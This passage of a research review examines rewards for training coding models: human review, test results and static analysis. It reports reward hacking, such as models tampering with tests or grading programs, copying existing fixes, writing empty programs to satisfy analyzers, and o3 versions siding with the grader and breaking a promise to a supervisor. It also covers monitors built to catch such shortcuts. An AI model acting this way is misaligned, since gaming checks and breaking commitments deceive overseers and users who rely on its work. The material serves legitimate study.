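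Tools only help if the reviewer uses them on the code under review. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) describes an AI reviewer that was allowed to run programs. It accepted none of 157 buggy programs, but it also rejected 26 of 143 correct ones. According to the logs, it ran commands in 171 of the 300 reviews. In 168 of these, it first replaced the program with its own fix, ran only the fix, and rejected the original.

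### Length and polish

A reviewer can also look at a defect and let it pass because the code around it looks good. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), a study of what practitioners write about reviewing, one practitioner complains that reviewers "pattern-match against 'looks professional' and approve faster". This is only an opinion, but Liu and colleagues measured a similar problem in reward models. They trained two models to choose the better of two programs. When they left the comments in the programs being judged, accuracy on correctness fell from 63.0% to 59.1% for one model and from 59.5% to 53.3% for the other. They suspect that good-looking comments disguised faulty code.

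Length can have a similar effect. Kadam cites research by Singhal and colleagues, who found that rising rewards in RLHF came largely from longer answers, though they did not study code. Expert maintainers may instead object to length, since METR's maintainers could give verbosity as a reason for rejection. But long patches are harder for them to check. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, define the verifiability of a coding model's work as the expected agreement between a person's verdict and the true one. They note that AI-written patches on SWE-bench Verified are consistently longer than the human fixes, even for models that solve most of the tasks.

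Reviewers' standards may also slip as they review more AI-written code. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that reviewers' approval rate for AI-written pull requests was 14.5 percentage points higher in the last tenth of their reviews than in the first. The pull requests had not become smaller, and approval of human-written ones fell over the same period. The study counted approvals rather than missed bugs, so it doesn't show whether reviewers became careless or learned when AI-written code deserves trust. If they became careless, a model trained on their verdicts would earn more reward over time without writing better code.

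More time probably helps reviewers if they spend it reading the code. In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe*, people who said they read AI-written code carefully were much less likely to accept it because it "looks right" (a correlation of −0.68). They were also less likely to accept code that later turned out to have a bug (−0.53). These are self-reports, and careful readers may differ from others in many ways. It is unclear whether experts are less swayed by polished code, because none of these studies compared them with beginners on this point.

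A simple tool can remove some of the polish. Liu and colleagues deleted comments before asking for verdicts on correctness, efficiency and security, and an automatic formatter could also make the layout uniform. But comments help make code maintainable, so it would make sense to collect one verdict on correctness without the comments and another on maintainability with them.

### Taste

Reviewers sometimes disagree even when nobody has missed anything. Researchers often measure agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for what chance would produce. In *Reassessing Java Code Readability Models with a Human-Centered Approach* (2024), developers rated the readability of AI-written Java code, and alpha was only 0.14. It was only slightly higher among more experienced developers, at 0.04 for beginners, 0.10 for intermediate developers and 0.16 for advanced ones.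 These scores may be low partly because most of the code was readable (93 pieces to 16, by majority vote), and alpha tends to be low when nearly everything belongs in one category.

But other data also suggest that readability is unusually contentious. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) reports an alpha of 0.23 among nine people who rated readability, compared with 0.50 to 0.75 for ratings of short descriptions of code.

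Developers with similar backgrounds agree more about readability. *Assessing Consensus of Developers' Views on Code Readability* (2024), a follow-up to the Java study, found agreement of 0.78 among such developers. The two studies used different statistics, so their numbers aren't directly comparable, and the later paper notes that such agreement may exist only within one company or a like-minded group.

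The same thing may explain why the choice of reviewer did not affect the number of changes in one project that Beller and colleagues studied. Its developers attributed this to long collaboration, in some cases more than eight years, and one was convinced that reviewing had given them a common understanding of how to write code. An expert from another project would not share that understanding. Differences in taste may also explain some of the disagreement behind the 68% approval rate for human patches in METR's study.

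More time, expertise or better tools won't eliminate such differences between projects, and there is no reason they should. Training can account for them by using verdicts from each project's own maintainers. Suppose the maintainers of half of all projects want a type check on every input and the rest want none. A reward averaged over all projects would neither favor nor penalize type checks, but a model given information about which project it is working on could learn both customs.

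GRPO suits this approach because it compares attempts only within a single task, and so within a single project. The same reviewer or panel should judge all the attempts at a task. If a strict maintainer judges four of eight attempts and a lenient one judges the other four, the rewards will depend partly on which reviewer judged each attempt.

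## Training on test results alone

Human judgments of code are expensive and sometimes wrong, so test results are still the usual reward for training coding models. This reward gives every passing attempt at a task the same advantage (zero if all attempts pass), so it can't teach a model to prefer clear code to convoluted code when both pass.

Training on test results alone neither rewards nor penalizes clarity directly. The model's code can become clearer, less clear or stay the same, depending on what else distinguishes the attempts that pass from those that fail.

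### How an unrewarded quality changes

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, give a formula for this. They call any measurable property of a model's answers a trait. One training update changes the trait's average level *T* by

Δ*T* = Cov(*ω*, *s*)

where *s* is an answer's score for the trait and *ω* is the factor by which the update multiplies that answer's probability. The covariance is positive if answers with more of the trait tend to become more likely. Biologists use the same formula, the Price equation, to describe how natural selection changes the average of a trait from one generation to the next.

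Suppose four of eight attempts pass the tests, and the update makes each passing attempt 10% more likely and each failing one 10% less likely. If three of the passing attempts and one of the failing ones are convoluted, the share of convoluted code rises from 50% to (3 × 1.1 + 1 × 0.9) / 8 = 52.5%. If two passing and two failing attempts are convoluted, the share stays at 50%. If one passing and three failing attempts are convoluted, it falls to 47.5%, and training on test results makes the code clearer.

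Soubki and colleagues checked the formula on a toy model with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each. With the same reward in every run, the trait rose when it was positively correlated with the quality that earned the reward and fell when the correlation was negative. They then trained a very small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic questions that came with a hint, which was sometimes wrong. Only correct answers earned a reward, but the model's tendency to follow wrong hints also changed, by about as much as the formula predicted.

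None of this involved code. The formula follows from its definitions by algebra, so it applies to convoluted code too, but finding out whether convoluted attempts pass more often than clear ones requires measurement. Every update changes the same model, so a habit that helps on hard tasks can spread to easy ones, even if every attempt at the easy ones passes.

A model trained on test results alone could pass more tests without writing better code. This may happen because effort spent on passing tests leaves less for quality, because the training algorithm has side effects, or because the model finds ways to pass without solving the task.

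### Competition for effort

Economists have studied this problem in how workers are paid. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, use the example of paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication in favor of the basic skills on the test. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) describes designing rewards for AI as a closely related problem.

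In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a worker divides effort between tasks and the employer pays a bonus for measured results. If the employer can measure only the first of two tasks, and measures it without error, the best bonus rate is

α = *B*₁ − *B*₂ × *C*₁₂ / *C*₂₂

*B*₁ and *B*₂ are the value to the employer of a little more effort on each task. *C*₂₂ is the rate at which extra effort on the unmeasured task becomes more costly to the worker. *C*₁₂ is the amount by which effort on one task raises the cost of effort on the other. If the worker dislikes risk, measurement error lowers the best bonus.

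In an example where *B*₁, *B*₂ and *C*₂₂ are all 1, the best bonus rate is 1 if the tasks don't affect each other (*C*₁₂ = 0). If they compete (*C*₁₂ = 0.5), the best rate drops to 0.5, because a larger bonus would draw too much effort away from the unmeasured task. If work on one task makes the other easier (*C*₁₂ = −0.5), the best rate rises to 1.5. The argument for weak incentives therefore depends on the tasks competing.

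Holmstrom and Milgrom also describe a case in which the best bonus is zero. A homeowner hires a contractor and can measure whether the work finishes on time, but not the contractor's attention to detail. The job is worthless without some attention to detail, the contractor divides a single supply of effort between detail and punctuality, and the contractor will do some work for a fixed wage. Any bonus for punctuality would then draw all of the effort to punctuality, so a fixed wage alone is best for the homeowner.

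A coding model doesn't dislike work, so the cost of effort has to represent something else, such as a limit on the length of an attempt. Steps the model uses to tidy a patch then can't be used to check another input. The contractor's willingness to work without a bonus roughly corresponds to the habits a model picks up from human code before reinforcement learning. But the equivalent of a fixed wage would be no reinforcement learning from tests at all, so the model wouldn't get better at passing them either.

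*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several attributes of the world and an AI whose objective includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so raising one attribute eventually means lowering another. The paper proves that, in this model, if the optimization converges, every attribute missing from the objective ends up at its lowest possible value.

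A simplified version of their example has two attributes, passing and clarity, whose squares can add up to at most 100. The developer values the sum of the two attributes. A model starts at 5 for passing and 8.7 for clarity, a total of 13.7. As training raises passing, the limit forces clarity down. The total first rises to 14.1, when both are at 7.1, then falls to 10, when passing is at 10 and clarity is at zero. Early gains in this kind of training are therefore not evidence that more of it will help.

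Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that the loss can become arbitrarily large. This requires that a missing attribute can fall low enough, and that pushing the attributes far enough in any direction leads to something impossible or undesirable.

Code may not fit two of their assumptions. Their objective can always reward a further gain in the attributes it includes, but a test reward has a maximum. Once every attempt passes, the advantages are zero, so the test reward no longer pushes the model to make its code less clear. Developers can restore that pressure by adding harder tasks. Their resource limit also rules out attributes that help each other. A model that works on a program for hundreds of steps has to reread its own code, and it may find bugs more easily if the code is clear. Clarity would then rise with the pass rate, at least up to a point.

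They offer two remedies for cases where the assumptions hold. One is to keep the AI from changing the attributes its objective leaves out. The original version of GRPO does something loosely similar by penalizing a model for moving far from its starting point, but that penalty applies to good and bad changes alike. The other remedy is for people to revise the objective regularly so that it covers whatever currently matters most.

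### Speed as a test case

Speed is a good quality for testing these ideas because a clock can measure it. In *RLPF*, Jing, Cui and colleagues (2026) trained the language model Qwen3-32B on 1,413 programming tasks in six languages. Each task came with a simple baseline program and a faster one written by a human expert. They compared rewarding correctness alone with rewarding both correctness and speed, which they call reinforcement learning from performance feedback (RLPF).

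RLPF bases most of a correct program's reward on how much of the gap between the baseline's running time and the expert's it closes. If the baseline takes 10 seconds and the expert's program takes 2, a program that takes 4 seconds closes 6 of the 8 seconds and earns 0.75. Beating the baseline adds 0.16, and matching the expert would add another 0.10. A correct program that is slower than the baseline still earns 0.15. Failed programs earn between −0.05 and 0.10, depending on whether they contained any code, compiled, and ran without crashing. If all eight attempts pass the tests but run at different speeds, they now usually have different advantages, so the model can learn from them.

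Jing and colleagues tested the results on 306 tasks of kinds absent from training. "Slow" here means no faster than the baseline.

| Reward in training | Correct | Correct and faster than baseline | Slow share of correct programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 11.1% | 8.2% | 26.5% |
| Correctness only | 50.0% | 31.7% | 36.6% |
| Speed only | 37.9% | 31.7% | 16.4% |
| RLPF | 54.6% | 46.4% | 15.0% |

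Test-only training produced many correct programs but did little to make them fast. Jing and colleagues found that the share of slow programs was 36.6% when they rewarded correctness alone, but between 15% and 22% in six variants with some reward for speed. Each figure comes from a single training run, so chance could have affected the results, although the share was far lower in all six variants.

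The table is weaker evidence that test-only training made programs slower than before. The share of correct programs that were slow rose from 26.5% to 36.6%, but the untrained model solved only 34 of the 306 tasks, nine of them with slow programs, so its true share could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 43%. The untrained model probably also solved the easier tasks, and the baseline may be easier or harder to beat on those. Test-only training raised the number of programs that were both correct and fast from 25 to 97, so someone who needs fast programs would be much better off with the trained model than the untrained one, though still worse off than with RLPF.

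*Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) reports a smaller improvement in unrewarded qualities. After GRPO training on correctness alone, the share of tasks a model solved on its first attempt rose from 35.2% to 39.6%. Two measures of how well it verified solutions also rose, from 26.8% to 28.5% and from 60% to 64%, though neither counted towards the reward. When the reward covered verification too, those measures reached 41.7% and 78%, and the share of tasks solved was also higher, at 43.0%. The unrewarded gains are small enough to be noise, but there is no sign of the decline expected if correctness and verification competed for the model's effort.

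### Longer answers as a side effect

An algorithm can also favor a trait for reasons unrelated to the task. The original version of GRPO divides each attempt's contribution to the update by the attempt's length. If two failed attempts have the same advantage of −0.58, but one is 1,000 tokens long and the other 4,000, the update discourages each token of the longer attempt only a quarter as strongly. Over many updates, failed attempts tend to grow longer. Among passing attempts, the update favors shorter ones, because it encourages each of their tokens more strongly.

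*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* identified this bias and removed it by no longer dividing by length. Kadam lists the bias as a plausible cause of verbose code. But the length is that of the whole response, which is largely reasoning in models that reason before answering, and Kadam knows of no direct measurement of whether verbose reasoning leads to verbose code.

Responses don't always get longer during training. *QiMeng-CodeV-R1* (2025) reports on training a model to write Verilog, a language for describing electronic circuits. Responses grew longer when the researchers used only difficult problems, but became shorter for part of the training when they left easy ones in. The bias would produce this pattern, because difficult problems lead to more failures. But difficult problems may also need more reasoning, which would have the same effect under any algorithm.

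*Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) reports that after training, the median number of steps a model took per task fell from 150 to 98 on one benchmark and from 102 to 78 on another, while the model solved tasks it had failed before. A step is an action such as running a command, so step counts are a poor measure of the length of the finished code. Still, the drop is evidence against the idea that rewarding correct results inevitably makes a model long-winded.

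### Weak tests and shortcuts

A model can earn the test reward with a wrong program if the tests are weak. Research cited in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) found that random errors in up to 15% of rewards do little harm to training, because they average out. Weak tests make the same mistake on the same task every time, so their errors don't average out.

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* tested the effect of training with tests that let wrong programs through, using basic Python problems that have both an ordinary and a stricter set of tests. The researchers fixed their predictions and analysis in advance and repeated the experiment with small models from several families. Models improved whether or not the tests let wrong programs through, and the results limit how large the average harm on new problems could have been. The share of wrong programs that earned a reward stayed flat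 during training, so these models did not learn to seek out the gaps in the tests.

Larger models that can run commands and search for information have more ways to pass the tests. The Qwen team, which develops Alibaba's language models, describes such a case in *The Verification Horizon* (2026). The team builds training tasks automatically from GitHub pull requests and, as in SWE-bench, keeps only those whose tests fail on the old code and pass on the fixed code. These tests detect the fix, but they may still have little to do with the written instructions.

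The team therefore built a judge to audit the tasks, using a language model that can explore the project and run commands. The judge assesses whether the instructions are clear enough and the tests match them. Some instructions were a few words long or referred to private chat discussions. Some tests checked a function unrelated to the instructions or required a misspelling from the original code.

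The team compared the judge's decisions with those of human annotators using F1, a score out of 100 that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. The best version of the judge scored about 91 on clarity but only 81 on whether the tests matched. It did better on the match when it was given the human fix. Judging the match is hard because the judge has to work out from the code what the tests cover.

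Tasks that the model never solved were much more likely to be faulty than those it usually solved. A developer who keeps the hardest tasks for training would therefore also keep many broken ones. A model trained on tasks that had passed the audit did better on the SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-bench Pro benchmarks, and about equally well on SWE-bench Verified.

The audit removes tasks with misleading rewards, but a model can still take shortcuts on sound tasks. The Qwen team found attempts in its training data in which the model searched the project's history, tampered with the tests or the grading program, fitted its code to the visible tests, or looked for an existing solution. The team had already removed later versions of the code from the project histories and cut off network access for tasks that didn't need it.

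Most of these shortcuts had a lower pass rate than the overall 60%. Attempts that involved tampering with the grading program passed only 41% of the time. The main exception was attempts that retrieved a finished solution, which passed 72% of the time but made up only 4% of the total. The team takes the low pass rates as a sign that its precautions made the other shortcuts less useful. But a model may try shortcuts mainly when it is stuck, in which case even a useful shortcut would have a low pass rate.

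### Training with a monitor

The Qwen team then trained a model with and without a monitor. The monitor checked each attempt's commands, network use and file changes against a list of suspicious patterns, and a match lowered the reward. During training, a language model read samples of recent attempts to find new kinds of shortcut, and the team added recurring ones to the list.

The results are averages over SWE-bench Verified, Multilingual and Pro:

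| | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests | 68.79% | 61.09% |
| Passed, but triggered the monitor | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| Passed without triggering it ("clean") | 40.22% | 60.53% |

The clean rate rose by 20 points even though the total pass rate fell by almost eight. The total fell on all three benchmarks, with the largest drop on Verified, from 77.8% to 65.7%. A developer who looked only at test results would have chosen the model that took shortcuts.

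The 20-point gain counts every flagged pass as a failure, even if the model could have solved the task without the shortcut. The unmonitored model could therefore honestly solve between 40% of the tasks, if none of its flagged attempts would have succeeded without the shortcut, and 69%, if all of them would have. The monitored model's total of 61% falls within that range, so the gain doesn't show that monitoring made the model better at programming. The monitored model could, however, pass about 60% of the tasks without any behavior on the list.

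The team also used the same monitor to train the model and to score it. A model trained this way could learn shortcuts that the monitor doesn't detect, and these would count as clean passes. Updating the list makes this less likely, but a separate check by people or a different monitor would be more convincing.

Without the monitor, the clean rate dropped sharply late in training while the pass rate stayed high. A short training run might therefore not have revealed the problem. Short training may also help explain why the small models in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* did not learn to exploit their tests, although they also had fewer opportunities to do so.

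A model that takes a shortcut by copying the fix the project's maintainers merged may produce a patch that is excellent by their standards. But training then reinforces searching for an existing fix, which won't work on new problems. The team's experiment measured only how the model arrived at its patches, not whether they were readable.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory suggests why a monitor can be useful even if the reward stays imperfect. An employer can direct a worker's effort by restricting other activities as well as by changing pay, and Holmstrom and Milgrom find that restrictions matter most when performance is hard to measure. Cutting off a coding model's network access and penalizing suspicious behavior are such restrictions. They work for behavior that someone can recognize and list, and it is much harder to list the ways code can be poorly structured or a name badly chosen.

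### Siding with the grader

A model might also learn to work out what the grader rewards and provide it, which is more general than any single shortcut. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested this on four versions of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, saved during a training run that was aimed at capabilities and included no safety training.

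A model that follows its grader's preferences behaves the same as one that follows its users' preferences when those preferences match. To distinguish the two, Højmark and colleagues gave two copies of a model false beliefs in which the preferences differ. They trained one copy on thousands of invented documents, such as articles and memos, in which the grader prefers one coding style and users prefer another. They trained the second on documents with the preferences swapped. If each copy writes in the style its documents attribute to the grader, the model is following the grader's preferences.

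The styles were deliberately trivial: two ways of building a list, single or double quotation marks, and two ways of handling errors. The researchers repeated the test with OpenAI's leadership and with European law in place of the users. On average over 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions of o3 sided with the grader more than earlier ones did, whichever authority the grader conflicted with. Behavior changed comparatively little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, so later versions had probably not just become more responsive to the documents in general.

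The trend was clear on short Python tasks but mixed on a set of programming exercises closer to ordinary development work. The method also wrongly indicated a slight lean towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks when Højmark and colleagues tried it on a model they had trained to please users. They attribute this to that particular model, which had leaned towards the grader before they trained it. A constant lean would matter less when comparing versions of o3.

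Researchers compared the open model gpt-oss-120b with a version that others had trained to cheat on tests. When they swapped the grader's supposed preferences, the original model's choice of style shifted towards those preferences by 33 percentage points on average, and the cheating version's shifted by 86. Cheating on tests thus went along with a much broader tendency to follow the grader's preferences.

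The effect extended beyond style to whether the model kept a promise. In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to finish the task. A late version of o3 broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finished tasks, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

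These experiments follow one training run and don't compare it with a run on a different reward, so they can't show that the test reward caused the change. If the pattern is general, it affects any attempt to train for code quality. A model that writes clear code to satisfy a grader may stop when only tests appear to count. It may also use the style it associates with grading, even in a project whose maintainers prefer another.

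### Does the code become harder to read?

Jing and colleagues' results on speed directly support the claim that test-only training fails to teach qualities outside the tests. The stronger claim, that it makes code less readable or more complex than before, is mostly an inference from the design of the reward and from the faults that reviewers find in AI-written code that passes the tests. Neither is evidence of how the same model wrote before the training.

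Direct before-and-after measurements of readability are hard to find. Of the 628 studies in Kadam's review, only 70 measured any quality other than the one they set out to improve. A study of training for correctness can therefore easily miss improvements or declines in style.

AI-written code also had faults before the test reward was widely used. Kadam cites an early study by Pearce and colleagues in which about 40% of 1,689 programs written by GitHub Copilot had security vulnerabilities. At the time, Copilot ran on a model that OpenAI had trained to imitate public code, so its faults can't have come from rewards for passing tests. In another evaluation that Kadam cites, static analyzers found style or maintainability problems in 1,930 of 4,066 ChatGPT solutions.

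Comparisons between current models give mixed evidence on whether training on tests harms code quality. Kadam tested thirteen of them and found that the more capable ones wrote more maintainable and more secure code, though not more efficient code. Developers use training on tests to make models more capable, so if it badly damaged maintainability, one might expect the more capable models to write less maintainable code. But Sonar, a company that sells a static analyzer, reported that one newer model passed more tests while its bugs were more severe. Models also differ in size, data and other training, so neither comparison can isolate the effect of the test reward.

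To isolate the effect of training on test results alone, an experiment could train one copy of a model on test results and another on the same tasks with an added reward for readability. Developers would then judge passing programs from both copies and from the original model, without knowing which model wrote each program. The comparison should include only tasks that all three solved, because a trained model could otherwise look worse merely for solving harder tasks, which need more complicated code.

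## Static analysis added to the reward

Developers can't judge every program in a training run, but a static analyzer can inspect one in under a second. In 2025 two research teams added an analyzer's results to the test reward and compared this with training on tests alone. Both teams' models learned to write code with fewer of the problems the analyzer looks for, usually without solving fewer tasks. It is less clear that the code became easier to maintain, because an analyzer checks only some of the qualities developers care about, and a model can satisfy those checks without improving the rest.

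### A score computed from warnings

Robeyns and Aitchison (2025), in *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO*, built a tool that runs several existing Python analyzers along with some checks of their own. It looks for problems with maintainability (such as overly complex functions, unused code and missing documentation), security, performance and reliability. Each issue has a weight that depends on its severity: 0.5 for "info", 1 for low, 2.5 for medium, 5 for high and 10 for critical. If *W* is the sum of the weights of all issues in a program, then

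quality score = 1 / (1 + *W*)

One of the training problems gives the model a poor program to improve. The program adds up the priorities of a list of tasks. It opens a log file that it never closes, and in two places it needlessly scrambles category names with MD5, an outdated method that analyzers report as a security weakness. It also lacks type annotations, which state what kind of data a function takes and returns, and a docstring, which describes what the function does.

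The paper doesn't list a severity for each kind of issue, so suppose each use of MD5 is rated as high, the unclosed file as medium, the missing annotations as low and the missing docstring as "info". Then *W* = 5 + 5 + 2.5 + 1 + 0.5 = 14, and the score is 1/15, or 0.07. Removing MD5 and the log file lowers *W* to 1.5 and raises the score to 0.40. Adding annotations then raises it to 0.67, and adding a docstring raises it to 1.

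In this example, fixing the security weakness and the unclosed file adds 0.33 to the score, while adding annotations and a docstring adds 0.60. A high-severity issue has ten times the weight of a missing docstring, but the score changes most when few issues remain. A model therefore gains more from fixing the last issues in a nearly clean program than from repairing a program with many.

The total reward also covers format (whether the answer contains one well-formed block of code) and correctness (the share of tests passed):

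reward = 0.2 × format + 0.3 × correctness + 0.5 × quality

Robeyns and Aitchison used this reward with GRPO to train three small models on 200 Python problems. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the problems, because existing programming exercises were too self-contained to bring out many differences in quality. A control run used the same training without the quality score. On problems held back from training, the paper reports these averages:

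| Model | Quality, baseline | Quality, with quality reward | Correctness, baseline | Correctness, with quality reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.766 | 0.878 | 0.567 | 0.690 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.859 | 0.894 | 0.601 | 0.609 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.791 | 0.864 | 0.305 | 0.217 |

To check whether the model had only learned to raise its analyzer score without writing better code, the researchers showed people pairs of solutions from the two versions of Qwen, unlabeled and in random order. The evaluators preferred the quality-trained version in 78.6% of 159 comparisons (95% confidence interval 71.6% to 84.3%). This is the best evidence in either team's work that such training improves code, because the evaluators' opinions played no part in the reward.

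The evaluation has some weaknesses. The paper calls the evaluators experts but doesn't say how many there were or what experience they had. They had to choose one program from each pair, so a slight preference counted as much as a strong one. The quality-trained Qwen also passed more tests, so some evaluators may have preferred its programs because they worked.

The paper's sample programs show mixed results. In one, the quality-trained Qwen removes an unused import and adds type annotations. In another, it adds an unused import and a type annotation that is worse than none because it misleads the reader. The annotation declares that a function returns a whole number, but the function sometimes returns the text "Overflow".

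### OLMo's loss of correctness

OLMo passed fewer tests with the quality reward than in the baseline, but the paper's table doesn't show whether the baseline is the control run or the original model before this training. Adding the quality score caused the drop if the baseline is the control run, but if it is the original model, the training procedure as a whole made OLMo worse at programming.

The paper's text compares models trained with and without the quality score, which suggests that the baseline is the control run. The total rewards in the same table support this. With a quality of 0.791 and a correctness of 0.305, the baseline OLMo's total under the full formula would be at least 0.5 × 0.791 + 0.3 × 0.305 = 0.487, even with a format score of zero. The table lists 0.410, so the baseline total must follow a different formula.

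The baseline totals fit well with a formula that omits the quality score. If the other two weights are scaled up proportionally, to 0.4 and 0.6, the three baseline totals imply format scores between 0.57 and 0.67. Under the full formula, the quality-trained models' totals imply format scores between 0.65 and 0.70. The baseline is therefore very probably the control run, and its totals aren't comparable with the others in the table because they come from a different formula. Under the full formula, OLMo's control run would have earned about 0.60 rather than the listed 0.410, compared with 0.631 for the quality-trained model.

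Adding the quality score thus lowered OLMo's correctness by nearly 30%, although the paper's conclusion reports no loss of correctness. The reward formula encouraged this trade, because losing 0.088 in correctness lowered OLMo's reward by 0.3 × 0.088 = 0.026, while gaining 0.073 in quality raised it by 0.5 × 0.073 = 0.037. OLMo was the smallest and weakest of the three models, and clean code may have been easier for it to learn than correct code. The table gives no error margins, so chance could also explain part of the loss.

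### A type checker as the detector

*Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a similar method called REAL. It uses MyPy, which checks Python code for missing or inconsistent types, to judge maintainability. In one example from the paper, a function for converting temperatures declares that the temperature is text and then divides it by a number. MyPy reports that text can't be divided by a number and that the function doesn't declare what it returns.

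The quality reward is all or nothing: 1 if the detector finds no issue and 0 otherwise. The method combines it with the share of tests passed:

reward = α × quality + (1 − α) × share of tests passed

The weight α lies between 0 and 1. Yao and colleagues' overview describes the two parts as averaged, which corresponds to α = 0.5. A program that doesn't run receives −1. One missing annotation lowers the reward as much as twenty do, so removing only some of the issues doesn't raise the reward.

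Yao and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder on 2,038 problems from APPS, the collection of exercises that Wen and colleagues also used, and trained further copies on each part of the reward alone. The table shows the results on 519 other problems for the smallest model (0.5 billion parameters) and the largest (7 billion). "Correct" means a program passed all its tests, and "clean" means MyPy found no issues.

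| Reward in training | 0.5B: correct | 0.5B: clean | 0.5B: both | 7B: correct | 7B: clean | 7B: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 19.7% | 21.8% | 5.0% | 59.0% | 15.8% | 10.8% |
| Tests only | 25.1% | 17.3% | 7.5% | 66.7% | 15.0% | 12.1% |
| Quality only | 4.4% | 99.8% | 4.4% | 56.5% | 94.4% | 54.1% |
| Tests and quality | 30.6% | 95.6% | 29.1% | 66.7% | 92.3% | 62.0% |

The combined reward made most programs clean and barely reduced correctness. The 7B model solved 66.7% of the problems with or without it, and the 3B model solved 55.5% with it and 56.1% without it. Simpler methods did worse. Asking the untrained 7B model for maintainable code raised its share of clean programs only from 15.8% to 23.1%. Training it to imitate clean solutions raised the share to 86.9%, but the model then solved only 52.6% of the problems.

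The small loss in correctness fits Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory, because adding type annotations takes little effort away from writing correct code and doesn't change what a program does. A reward for better structure might reduce correctness more, since restructuring a program can break it.

### Test-only training and security

In the tests-only runs, training made the models' code much less secure than before. It had little effect on MyPy results, except that the smallest model's share of code that passed MyPy fell by about four percentage points.

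Yao and colleagues tested security partly with SafeSQL, a set of tasks in which a program builds a database query from user input. Pasting the input into the query lets an attacker type in commands that the database will run, so the safe method passes the input to the database separately. Yao and colleagues wrote a detector that traces whether unchecked input can reach the database.

Before training, the 7B model wrote 55 working programs for 85 test tasks, and the detector found no flaws in 50 of them. After training on tests alone, it wrote 74, but the detector found flaws in all but three. With the combined reward, it wrote 73, and the detector found no flaws in any of them. Test-only training also made the two smaller models' working programs much less secure.

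The tests checked only whether a program retrieved the right data, so they did not reward the safe method over the unsafe one. Pasting the input into the query is probably easier to get right, in which case unsafe attempts would have passed more often and training would have reinforced them. The team designed its detector to catch as many flaws as possible, even at the risk of false alarms, but false alarms alone would not explain why the same detector accepted most of the 7B model's working programs before training and almost none afterwards.

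### Why empty programs score well

When Yao and colleagues rewarded quality alone in early experiments on a different set of tasks, the model learned to write empty programs or programs that contained only comments. These programs earned a high reward because they had no code in which the analyzer could find problems.

Training can reach this result gradually. Suppose each line of code has a 5% chance of triggering a warning. A 20-line program then has a 36% chance of being clean, a five-line program a 77% chance and an empty one a 100% chance. Shorter programs get higher rewards on average, so each update makes the model's programs a little shorter. If no test checks whether the program still works, nothing stops the programs from shrinking.

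Robeyns and Aitchison found that their quality-trained models wrote shorter code than the control models. They count this as an advantage because it makes the models cheaper to run. They may be right, but a reward based on the number of warnings would favor shorter code even if it were no better.

On the APPS problems, 99.8% of the 0.5B model's programs were clean after quality-only training, but only 4.4% were correct. Some of the wrong programs may have been empty, but a wrong program with flawless annotations earns the same reward as an empty one. The 7B model lost little correctness under the same reward. It could already solve most of the problems, so adding annotations to its usual programs may have been an easy way to satisfy MyPy.

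Kadam's review describes other cases in which code did well in static analysis without being good. In one study, nearly empty output received a perfect score on the Maintainability Index, which combines a program's length and complexity. In another, a language model revised code until the analyzer CodeQL found no more problems, but human reviewers rejected 55% of the revisions.

Adding a test reward makes empty programs less attractive, but it needs enough weight to deter them. Under Robeyns and Aitchison's formula, an empty block of code would earn 0.7 if the analyzer found nothing to report, with 0.2 for format and 0.5 for quality. The task-priority program would also earn 0.7 if it no longer used MD5 or the log file and passed every test, but still lacked annotations and a docstring. It would get 0.2 for format, 0.3 for tests and 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.2 for quality. The quality-trained OLMo averaged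 0.631, which is less than the empty block would earn.

OLMo didn't learn this, probably because GRPO can reinforce only attempts the model makes, and a model asked to improve a program rarely returns an empty one. REAL has a similar weakness. If α is 0.5, an empty program that runs but fails every test scores 0.5, the same as a program that passes every test but lacks one annotation.

### How much of maintainability a type checker covers

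Type annotations help maintainers. They show what types of arguments a function takes, and if someone changes the function, a type checker can find other parts of the program that no longer match it. In ISO/IEC 25010 terms, they mainly support analysability and modifiability.

But a type checker can't detect an unclear name, a misleading comment or a function that does too many things. If the same type annotations were added to the clear and cryptic versions of the delivery-fee function, MyPy would accept both, so REAL would reward them equally. MyPy would also accept code that duplicates a function the project already has, as one patch in METR's earlier study did.

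Most of REAL's improvement on this measure may come from added type annotations. MyPy reported missing annotations as issues, and people rarely write them in short exercises. Adding them could therefore raise the share of clean programs from 15.8% to 92.3% with little other change to the programs.

Robeyns and Aitchison's tool covers more aspects of maintainability, including complexity, unused code and functions with too many inputs, but it can only check whether a docstring exists, not whether it is accurate. Kadam reviews a comparison of 787,562 pairs of human-written and AI-written functions, which found that complexity measures added little information beyond the size of the code.

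Cognitive complexity, a newer measure that penalizes nested code, has better support. An analysis of about 24,000 ratings found that it correlated with how long people took to understand code and how difficult they found it. The results were mixed on whether it correlated with how correctly they understood the code.

Analyzers also give different results. When researchers ran two security analyzers on the same AI-written programs, Bandit reported problems in 28% to 46% of them and CodeQL in 9% to 17%. Models trained with different analyzers would therefore learn different standards for secure code.

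### Comparing methods at equal cost

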